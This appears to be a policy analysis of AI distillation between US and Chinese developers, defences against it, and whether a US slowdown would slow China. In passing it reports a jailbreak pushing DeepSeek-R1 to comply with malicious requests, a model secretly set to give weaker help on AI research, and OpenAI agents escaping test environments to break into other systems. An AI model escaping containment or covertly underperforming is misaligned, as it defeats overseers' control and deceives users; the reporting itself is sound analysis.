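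If US companies did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese companies, as Parrack estimates, and nothing leaked, Chinese companies would make about 53% as much progress each year, and their lag would grow by almost six months a year. CNAS (2025) expected the capability gap to widen as the chip controls took hold, but it has not clearly widened when measured in months. Leaks may have made up the difference, or the US advantage in research speed may be smaller than Parrack thinks. It is also easier to repeat a result than to get it first, which may have helped keep the gap from growing.

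Compute is valuable for running models as well as developing them. Even if China had the best American model, it could run far fewer copies of it. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. With China's total compute set at 1 unit and the American total at 9, that leaves 0.5 and 8.5. The ratio falls to 15 if three American companies each match China's research compute. The extra copies could look for software flaws, design drugs or do office work, and the United States would keep this advantage no matter which algorithms leaked.

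Chinese developers can still get access to chips through smuggling and rented data centres, and a developer that trains on Claude's answers benefits from Anthropic's chips without having them. China could also combine its companies' compute into one project, which would cancel much of the 3.5-fold advantage if American companies kept working separately. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

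### If AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, could make a lead of a few months much more valuable. Gan's scenario covers 18 months, starting with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ending with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the leader needs about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1.

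In that scenario, a follower that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by only 0.1 after six months, but by 0.7 at the end. By then, ordinary leaks would be too slow to stop the gap from growing. Gan assumes that they close about 11% of the gap each month, which at the end is less than 0.08 a month, while the leader advances by about 0.35. Stealing the leader's weights would close the whole gap at once. A short lead could therefore become very large if the leader can protect its weights.

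Whether progress will accelerate like this is uncertain. Davidson accepts that methods that work only in very large training runs weaken the case for rapid improvement through software alone, but he thinks the effect is probably small. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period will be 2027 and 2028, with Chinese chipmakers still catching up. If that is right, compute and self-improvement would reinforce each other in the American companies' favour.

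Even a very large lead in AI might not be decisive in a conflict. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence, making the enemy's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. But the mere possibility of losing its deterrent could alarm a rival. States have gone to war to stop others from gaining a decisive advantage, though Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI, partly because both sides have nuclear weapons. A lead may therefore become more dangerous to hold as it appears more decisive.

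### Copying the capability without the safeguards

If a developer distils a model by asking it only for programs and mathematical proofs, the developer gets few examples of the model refusing dangerous requests. The student model can then become more capable without learning the same restraint. This happened on a small scale when Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on o1's maths answers, after which the Qwen model did worse on one safety test.

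Leading Chinese models often have weaker safeguards than American ones. In a CAISI test cited by Anthropic, a DeepSeek-R1 version from May 2025 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many of their models are also open-weight, so users can remove any safeguards.

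These figures don't show that copying caused the weakness. DeepSeek could have trained R1 to refuse more requests, and a model developed without any American help might have had safeguards just as weak. But leaks do make such models arrive sooner. If distillation saves a Chinese developer four months, a model with American-level skills and few safeguards becomes available to everyone four months earlier, and defenders have that much less time to prepare.

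This is also where the early race models leave out the most. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, which assumes the danger ends once the first AI is safe. That assumption matters a great deal in one of Gan's calculations, where both countries pause for 24 months and continue their safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger for everyone, for example with some defensive measure, but 79% if the follower also has to finish safely by itself.

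Part of the difference comes from Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The exact percentages mean little because they come from an illustrative scenario. But if a less careful developer catches up a few months later, the leader's caution protects others only if the leader has used its head start to build defences or its safety methods have spread as quickly as its capabilities.

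## Ways to reduce the leakage and what they cost

American companies can make distillation slower and more expensive, but nothing they have tried has stopped it. Anthropic described a set of defences in February 2026. Two months later, what it calls the largest campaign against Claude began, which it attributes to Alibaba. Most defences also make the product worse for honest customers, so a company that makes them too strict will lose business to a less careful rival.

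### Checking customers and spotting mass extraction

A company can start by checking who opens an account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want light identity checks for API customers, particularly those who buy in bulk, like banks' checks against money laundering. This would hinder resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once. They also suggest suing the resellers, since courts may be able to reach them even when they can't reach a Chinese developer. Identity checks take honest customers' time and some of their privacy, and don't reveal what a properly registered customer does with the answers.

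So a company also has to watch how customers use the model. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts do not. Anthropic has built classifiers to find such patterns. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, also recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

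Detection is difficult partly because copiers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 900 copier accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so if the company banned every flagged account, most of the banned accounts would be honest. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes a milder response, in which Fable 5 passes suspected distillation requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

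Comparing many accounts should reduce false alarms, because unrelated customers rarely act in coordinated ways. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a very important research direction, but infers from company reports that such detection now mostly happens after the copier already has the text. Anthropic did catch MiniMax while its campaign was still running, but MiniMax still obtained over 13 million exchanges.

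Each company sees only its own traffic, so Anthropic shares technical warning signs with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In an April 2026 memo, the White House promised to share what it knows about distillation campaigns and to help companies coordinate, ASIS International reports. Sharing warnings takes little effort, but Anthropic gives no figure for how much copying this has prevented. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are becoming gatekeepers that can raise barriers to rivals in the name of national security.

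### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show API customers only a summary of a model's reasoning trace. Javaheri and colleagues tested how well this protects against distillation, using an open teacher model whose full traces they could see. Immediately after distillation, a student model trained with the help of summaries did worse than one trained on the full traces, but the difference almost disappeared after both went through reinforcement learning. Tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results.

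This is probably because the teacher only has to train the student until it sometimes solves hard problems. Reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably. Earlier tests of defences, including one by Anthropic, stopped before this stage, which made the defences look stronger than they were. The new experiments covered only maths and students with up to 3 billion parameters. But leading Chinese developers use reinforcement learning, so the older tests are probably less realistic.

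Summaries still make copiers do more work, and they prevent traces from exposing private information such as passwords. But customers see less of how the model reached its answer.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer protection for the full traces. During a long conversation, the API gives the customer Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue. The API now returns an error if the earlier messages, instructions or tools have changed. For several models this check applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, but for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts. On some models, the encrypted reasoning also works only in the account that created it or a linked one, which makes it harder for a banned copier to continue from another account.

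This inconveniences developers who edit conversations for legitimate reasons, such as shortening them. They have to change their software or let the API drop the old reasoning, which can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes. Anthropic has not published test results for the measure. It protects full traces but not summaries and final answers, which were almost as useful as full traces for training the small student models in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments.

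### Making answers teach less

A company could also try to make its model's answers useful to readers but bad for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher model chooses each token. A text can often continue in several reasonable ways, and the method favours those that would make a student model trained on them perform worse.

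The company doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it uses a small stand-in model with weights θ. Let ℓ(θ) be the stand-in's loss on a task such as maths problems. The company wants to know whether training on a token x would increase that loss, but trying this out for every possible token would take far too long. It therefore calculates once the direction in which a small change of the weights would increase the loss fastest, g = ∇ℓ(θ). It then saves a second copy of the stand-in, moved slightly in that direction, with weights θ + εg. The harm from each token is approximately

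Δ(x) = [ln p(x | θ + εg) − ln p(x | θ)] / ε

where p(x | θ) is the probability the stand-in gives to x after the text so far. A token has a positive Δ if the worsened copy considers it more likely than the original does. The shortcut works because two quantities are equal for very small steps: how fast training on x raises the loss, and how fast a move along g raises ln p(x). Both are the inner product of g and the gradient of ln p(x).

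The teacher then chooses x with a probability proportional to

exp(ln p_T(x) / τ + λΔ(x))

Here p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher generates text normally. Suppose τ = 1, λ = 0.5, and there are three possible tokens.

| Token | Normal probability | Δ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 60% | −1 | 35.6% |
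| Reasonable alternative | 39% | +1 | 62.8% |
| Probable mistake | 1% | +1 | 1.6% |

The teacher now prefers the alternative wording but still rarely makes the mistake. Over thousands of tokens, such changes can mislead a student.

Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The teacher could still solve 70% of the problems on a maths test even when training on its answers made the student worse. Raising the temperature instead, until the answers did equal damage, reduced the teacher's score to 20%. The student and the stand-in came from different model families, so a company wouldn't need to guess the copier's model exactly.

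Later tests were less encouraging. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with different assumptions about the copier. The original test allowed one request per question, and the student lost about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher lost 20%. With at least two requests per question, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings. At stronger settings, honest customers would also have to ask repeatedly to get a correct answer, and a copier who asked as often as they did could still recover almost all of the lost accuracy.

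Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students of the first two teachers did almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher, and better than a model that had no teacher. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it left the teacher barely usable. The researchers think that even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial product.

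The September advisory recommends altering answers only for suspected copiers. That spares most customers, but anyone flagged by mistake gets worse answers without knowing why. In June, Anthropic set Fable 5 to give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologised after an outcry and promised to make the limits visible. Anthropic had hidden them because users can probe visible limits, according to a statement quoted in the article. Fable's distillation safeguard was separate and visible from the start, but customers would have the same reason to object to secretly altered answers.

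### Watermarks as evidence

A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it can help prove it. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Unmarked text should contain about equal numbers of tokens from each. If k of N tokens come from the favoured half, the detector calculates

z = (k − N/2) / √(N/4)

If 560 of 1,000 tokens are favoured, z is 3.8, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 10,000 tries. In 100,000 tokens, a favoured share of only 51% gives a z of 6.3. A detector with enough text can therefore find a very faint preference, which matters because a student model may inherit only a weak trace of its teacher's watermark.

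Javaheri and colleagues note that watermarks often disappear when someone rephrases the text, so a missing watermark proves little. But publishing a clear one would make the Treasury Secretary's claim about watermarks in Chinese models much easier to judge.

### Keeping the best models back

Nobody can distil a model through an API if its developer doesn't offer one. Withholding a model is therefore the most reliable defence, but also the most expensive, because the company loses sales. Its customers also lose a useful tool. A developer can instead restrict requests on particular subjects. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity requests reportedly stopped a rival who wanted to use it to improve a model's hacking skills. Such limits also hinder people who defend networks.

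A rival may develop a withheld capability anyway. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint investigation with the House committee on China, cites an American developer's assessment of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. In September the developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model might have arrived sooner if Mythos had been on sale, but withholding Mythos gained Anthropic at most a few months in this field.

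### Sanctions and chip limits

A government can punish copying that companies fail to prevent. The Commerce Department could put developers that do this on its Entity List. Anyone exporting goods under US control to them would then need a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Wildeford and Bearman think a listing would also make cloud providers and chip distributors wary of dealing with these developers.

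Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List is not enough to stop distillation. Zhipu (Z.ai) is already on the list, yet the September advisory accuses it of having distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. A listing restricts a company's imports, but distillation depends on access to a model's answers.

Financial sanctions could do more harm to companies with large businesses abroad, such as Alibaba. Wildeford and Bearman propose using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. It lets the government block foreigners from transactions under US jurisdiction if they steal trade secrets or provide significant support for the theft, as resellers might. The government first used the act in February 2026, but treating a model's answers as trade secrets would be a new interpretation. Fedasiuk also thinks the government already has the legal powers it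 needs.

Sanctions need reliable evidence, and the September advisory contains at least one error about dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025. The mistake doesn't disprove the wider accusation, but it gives the accused companies an easy reply and is a reason to publish more of the underlying evidence before imposing penalties.

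Anthropic's preferred remedy is tighter limits on chips. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company repeated this demand in July, citing distillation. The results on reinforcement learning support part of its argument. A student model gains the most from copied answers when its developer then trains it extensively with reinforcement learning, which requires the developer's own chips. But scarce chips also make distillation more attractive. Xiao adds that outside restrictions encourage China to build its own technology and raise costs for everyone by splitting the world into rival blocs.

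### What Washington had done by late 2026

So far the US government has mostly made accusations and given advice. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging it to do so and asking Congress to pass the main bill on the subject.

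The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced that bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), on 22 April, a day before the White House memo (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The vote was 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June the bill's sponsor also offered largely the same text as an amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026).

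The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would require the government to assess attacks on American closed models and publish a list of the attackers. According to Legisletter, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to decide whether to put them, and companies they own at least half of, on the Entity List. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it would also allow sanctions that freeze the attackers' assets.

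Two other bills deal with the same problem. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) calls the extraction of closed models' capabilities by "persons of concern" a threat. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in the House in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The standards could help smaller American developers who can't afford their own security research, but they would not punish anyone.

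The House committees' November report recommends sharing more threat information and penalizing illicit extraction. It also calls for American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models and better records of where companies use the Chinese ones. According to Axios, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models may not hold up over time as methods for detecting and limiting distillation improve. Tests of those methods so far give little reason for confidence in them. A commentary published by Lawfare expressed doubt that the White House plan would frighten Chinese developers.

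### Who would pay for a broad ban

A general ban on distillation would affect many developers who have nothing to do with China. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that his institute's Olmo models learned from both open and closed models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly". Lambert expects American universities and small companies to obey a ban and Chinese companies to ignore it.

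He also worries about rules that would make it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models. American researchers have no immediate substitute, and he thinks it would take at least six months to build new models that many people adopt. In the meantime, some researchers would move to closed systems or change fields.

Fedasiuk thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. He also thinks that making all models impossible to distil would protect two or three large companies and hurt everyone else. Toner thinks distillation is probably not the main reason China stays close. If so, a broad ban would do this harm for limited gain.

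All three objections are weaker against a rule aimed at fraud. Fedasiuk would punish companies that use deception on an industrial scale, and Lambert would call their conduct "jailbreaking or abuse". H.R. 8283, a bill before the U.S. Congress, makes a similar distinction by describing training within the model owner's terms as legitimate research and directing its penalties at "entities of concern".

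However, this leaves companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to decide what counts as authorised, and their terms restrict or forbid training competing models. An American university that breaks these terms may not face sanctions under the bill, but the bill doesn't protect it either. A rule against using false identities or bypassing technical protections would be clearer. It would not stop Chinese developers from learning from open-weight models or from text that others had already collected, and probably no acceptable rule could.

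### Publishing less research

None of these measures affects research papers. American companies already keep their best training methods secret, so publishing less would mainly affect universities, open-weight projects and the partial disclosures that companies still make. It would delay Chinese developers, but probably not for long when they can guess the method, as DeepSeek did with o1 in about four months.

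Publishing less would also hurt American developers. They learn from one another's papers and from Chinese work such as GRPO and MuonClip, and Chinese developers might respond by publishing less too. Companies might lose researchers who want public credit for their work, though it is unclear how many. Since most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, making those institutions less attractive could help China.

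Publishing a defence lets outside researchers find its weaknesses, as happened with antidistillation sampling. Savani and colleagues published the method in 2025, and in 2026 researchers in Zurich and Oxford showed that it protects much less than the first results suggested. The Oxford group also found that companies' own tests of their defences had left out an important stage of training. If a company had kept such a defence secret, it might have relied on it for much longer.

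Companies can publish some safety findings, but not all, while withholding capability methods. They can usually describe dangerous behaviour, accidents and the weaknesses of safeguards without explaining how to train a stronger model. Javaheri and colleagues did something similar. They showed their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before publication, and released all their code except the part that extracts hidden reasoning traces.

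Safety research is harder to separate from capabilities research when a method makes a model both safer and more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences, partly to make it do what people want. The same approach later helped turn language models into successful commercial assistants. One test is whether a developer with no interest in safety would still want the method. Such a developer would have wanted training on human preferences. It would not want a better way to make models refuse requests for weapons, so that method could be shared freely.

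Evidence about the pace of AI research, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment, is another difficult case. Showing such evidence to independent reviewers in confidence preserves some outside scrutiny, but everyone else has to trust the reviewers, and other developers learn little they could use to make their own models safer.

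## Whether a US slowdown would also slow China

No acceptable defence stops the leaks completely, so Chinese developers would keep learning from American work during a slowdown. Some people expect China to slow down too, because it would have less to learn, but others expect it to use the leaks to catch up while the United States waits.

### Why racing may gain little

When a US company speeds up, it reaches each new capability earlier, but Chinese developers can also start learning from that capability earlier. The US lead therefore grows by less than the time the company gains, and both countries get dangerous capabilities sooner. A slowdown would shrink the US lead by less than the length of the delay and give everyone more time before those capabilities arrive.

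According to *America First*, people want a treaty with China mainly because they fear that China would otherwise overtake the US. If Chinese progress follows public American models, the essay argues, coordination among American companies might achieve nearly as much as a global agreement, and much faster. The essay is pessimistic about a global agreement, citing the World Trade Organization as an example of how badly multilateral bodies can work and noting that Chinese leaders have already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI.

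Other writers doubt that a lead is worth much effort, for reasons that don't depend on distillation. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that one country can dominate only if it makes a breakthrough it can keep from others, and that the competition has been too close for that. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI technology is too widespread and moves too fast for secrecy to contain it.

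A slowdown may also delay US developers less than it seems. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Over the summer of 2026, the company's AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere. If a steadier pace prevents such setbacks, it might not slow the United States at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that AI safety measures affect the race too little to matter. That may be true of tests and reporting rules, but a slowdown meant to gain a year or more is a much bigger step.

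### Why waiting may let China catch up

The opposing argument is that Chinese developers could keep advancing after US developers stopped. They could still learn from published papers and the last American models, which would remain on sale, while doing their own research.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win the race: reaching superintelligence first, or making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, because nobody can inspect or recall a model that anyone may download and change. China is already ahead in open models, and Leavy cites a count of three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. This part of his argument doesn't depend on how much China copies, because American companies could lose foreign users to free Chinese models even if those models never overtook the best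 American ones.

Members of the Trump administration have made similar arguments. According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance worried that if the United States paused for safety, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thinks moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't quite do what people intend).

CEPA, a Washington think tank, also expects China to develop advanced AI whatever the United States does, probably within a few years. It notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied in China and reportedly recruited his research team there. CEPA takes the success of two Chinese developers as evidence of real ability, however much their models, R1 and Kimi K3, owe to distillation. If that ability explains most of their success, a US slowdown would do little to slow China.

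### A simple model of the gap

A small model can show when each argument is right. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are chosen to be simple, not estimated from data. It rearranges the catch-up formula that Gan uses, so that it describes the gap between the two countries:

change in G per year = g − h − kG

G is the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers. The model measures it in months of progress, where one month of progress is what American developers achieved in a month before any slowdown. The other three quantities are:

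- g, American progress per year, which is 12 before the slowdown;
- h, homegrown Chinese progress per year;
- k, the rate at which leaks close the gap.

In Gan's formula, China's speed is h + kG. Epoch AI lists three ways of keeping up: finding better methods and data, which counts towards h, and replication and distillation, which count towards kG.

If the gap holds steady at seven months and half of China's progress is homegrown, China makes 6 months of progress a year on its own (h = 6) and gets the other 6 from leaks. Dividing those 6 months by the seven-month gap gives k = 6/7, or about 0.86.

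Now suppose the United States slows from 12 to 9. The gap shrinks until American progress again equals Chinese progress, at

G = (g − h) / k = (9 − 6) / 0.86 = 3.5

China eventually slows to 9 too. After a year the gap is still five months, and China is progressing at 10.3. The United States loses half its lead but stays ahead as long as it keeps up this speed.

If the United States stops altogether, China catches up in about ten months. If the United States also closes every leak at the same time, China takes 14 months. These results depend heavily on how much of China's progress is homegrown, as the next table shows. Each row adjusts k so that the gap was steady at seven months before the stop.

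| Homegrown progress a year (h) | Rate of leaks (k) | Months until China draws level if leaks continue | Months if leaks also stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 13 | 28 |
| 0 | 1.71 | Never | Never |

Both arguments about leaks fit this table. Critics of pacing compare the two columns within a row, and leaks help China catch up faster in every row where it has both some leaks to learn from and some research of its own. Supporters compare different rows, and China takes longer to catch up in lower rows, where leaks explain more of its past progress. The comparison between rows matters more for a decision to slow down, because nobody can close all the leaks at once, and it favours the supporters if h is low.

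Catch-up times also depend on the size of the gap, and are proportional to it if half of China's progress is homegrown. At Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months, China would catch up with a United States that had stopped advancing in about six months. At the nine-month lag that Ahmed warns of, it would take twelve and a half. A newer figure comes from a forum exchange under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), where a commenter notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed exactly six months earlier. At that lag, China would catch up in about eight months.

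### What speed does to arrival dates

The model also shows the gains from racing. Suppose the United States, at its old speed, would reach some dangerous capability in two years. The table gives the number of months until each country has it.

| US speed | United States | China, if h = 0 | China, if h = 6 | China, if h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19 | 26 | 27 | 31 |
| 12 | 24 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
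| 9 | 32 | 39 | 37 | 31 |
| 6 | 48 | 55 | 48 | 31 |

If half of China's progress is homegrown, racing at 15 instead of 12 extends the US lead in reaching the capability from seven months to eight, but both countries reach it four or five months earlier. Slowing to 9 delays the capability by eight months in the United States and six in China, which cuts the US lead to five months.

If China depends entirely on leaks, the US head start is seven months no matter how fast the United States goes. If China is independent, racing at a speed of 15 gives the United States a 12-month head start, while slowing to 9 means China gets the capability first.

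In this model, the United States can slow to China's homegrown speed without losing its lead, though at that speed the lead shrinks to almost nothing. If the United States stays below that speed for long enough, China overtakes it. This makes h more important than the lag.

### Where the main proposals fit

The argument in *America First* works only if h is low. If h is zero or close to it, American companies can slow down almost as much as they like. But h is unlikely to be that low, because DeepSeek and Moonshot have strong engineering. Even Anthropic lists talent among the reasons Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones.

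Amodei wants more time than a slowdown that sacrifices little might provide. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used it for safety work. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. He expected a coordinated slowdown to provide the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

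Whether that is possible depends on h and on how close the critical level is. If that level is two years away at the old speed, gaining an extra year means slowing to 8. With h at 6, the United States still gets there four months before China. Gaining two extra years means slowing to 6, which cuts the lead to about two weeks. If the critical level is only one year away, gaining one extra year means slowing to 6, half the old speed. Gaining two means slowing to 4, and China catches up after 19 months. The shorter horizon deserves attention because Amodei himself fears that a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. If China's progress is independent of US progress, China reaches the critical level first in all four cases.

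In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rules out stopping or pausing, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes legislation with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve its next ones. He also wants to keep restrictions on chip exports while seeking to cooperate with China on safety.

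Parrack reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that the United States has so much more compute that it can pace itself without losing its lead. An American company could match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its chips, or use twice as much compute on research as its Chinese competitor and still extend its lead. In the model, this makes g a choice the United States can reverse, because American companies can speed up again if the gap shrinks too far. Parrack also wants to use the time to protect the companies against espionage, which would lower k. He considers three ways his argument could fail: China might pool its compute while American companies can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

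The AI Futures Project would go further and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the United States would then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while looking for ways to slow China down.

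In the model, that fallback means keeping g just above h and trying to lower h. If h is between 3 and 12, the initial pause would have a deadline of seven to 13 months, and the United States would probably want to resume well before it lost its lead. Negotiators would have to agree quickly on a treaty on a completely new subject.

tilmanr and Schaeffer ask about the gap directly. They want American companies to pace themselves even if no deal with China is possible, an approach known as "Domestic-first Plan A", so they need to know what the gap would look like during a slowdown. In the model, the answer is (g − h)/k once the gap has settled. They give distillation special attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and seems easier to fix than other leaks.

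Their list of US-derived capabilities also includes smuggled chips, training environments bought from suppliers, espionage, researchers who return to China, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their work. Some of these fit the model poorly. A smuggled chip, for example, is as useful to a developer two months behind as to one seven months behind, so a slowdown would not make it less useful. It therefore belongs in h, even though it comes from the United States.

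The measures companies have adopted or proposed are small compared with the gap. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the measures' effects.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research | About two months |
| Waiting 14 days, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About two weeks |

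The project expects the longer waiting period to delay the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to five months. It also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks its method slightly understates the effect. These delays are all shorter than six months, so they wouldn't erase the US lead even if China needed no leaks. Abu Baker makes the same point about a one-month slowdown, which he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could achieve by agreeing among themselves. The critics' objection is therefore much weaker against these measures than against a slowdown of a year or more, especially if the measures allow time to improve security.

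### Slower releases without slower research

*America First* suggests that companies could also preserve the US lead by releasing new capabilities more slowly while continuing internal research at nearly the old speed. Chinese developers can learn only from what they can access, so they would slow down more than the American companies.

The model can represent this by letting leaks depend on the gap between China and the best public American model. If American companies hold every model back for an extra three months, and nothing leaks from inside the companies, the gap between China and their internal models settles at ten months instead of seven. China eventually returns to its old speed, because a fixed delay sets it back only once.

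A widening delay has a lasting effect. Suppose internal progress stays at 12 a year while the public frontier advances at 9, with h still at 6. After two years, China is about ten months behind the internal frontier and still losing ground, but only about four months behind the public frontier. Anyone comparing released models would therefore think China was catching up.

However, slower releases address the wrong risk if the greatest danger is inside the companies. The incidents that led to the calls for pacing involved powerful, unreleased models that broke out of their test environments. Employees, spies and hackers can also take knowledge out of a company that has released nothing. Slower releases would also leave the public, including independent safety researchers, knowing less about what the strongest models can do.

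Parrack would instead limit the compute that companies spend on research and let them continue to release and sell models. This would slow internal progress, which is better for safety, but US advances would still reach Chinese developers. If a company pauses its research while it still has unreleased models, the public frontier will keep moving for a while, and Chinese developers will keep getting new models to learn from during the pause. A slowdown meant to slow both countries therefore has to cover both research and releases.

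### If China tries harder or gets more chips

The model treats h as fixed, but a US slowdown could raise it. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* describes a Chinese strategy of building robots, drones and other AI-enabled hardware, and of quickly following the leaders with open models. It reports little sign so far that China has committed itself to building human-level AI by using ever more compute. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly attributes Chinese developers' different goals to industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. If so, h reflects China's current strategy, and China could do more if a US slowdown put first place within reach.

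If the United States slows to 9 and China responds by raising its homegrown progress from 6 to 10, China catches up after about 27 months. If China raises it only to 8, it does not catch up, but the gap shrinks to little more than a month.

Some of the increase might happen without any government decision. If there were less to copy, engineers who collect and filter answers from Claude could do other research, and use the same chips for it. A developer that now gets half its progress from leaks may therefore keep more than half its present speed without them.

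A fast US race might also raise h. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that feared such an advantage would have a strong reason to pool its companies' chips and spend much more. So China's response is a problem for both strategies, and nobody knows which strategy would provoke a stronger one.

More chips would raise h, China's homegrown speed, more predictably. Under the square-root rule that Gan uses, doubling China's compute would raise h from 6 to about 8.5. If the United States slowed to 9, its lead would then be just over two weeks instead of three and a half months. With four times the compute, h would be 12, and China would take the lead if the United States slowed down.

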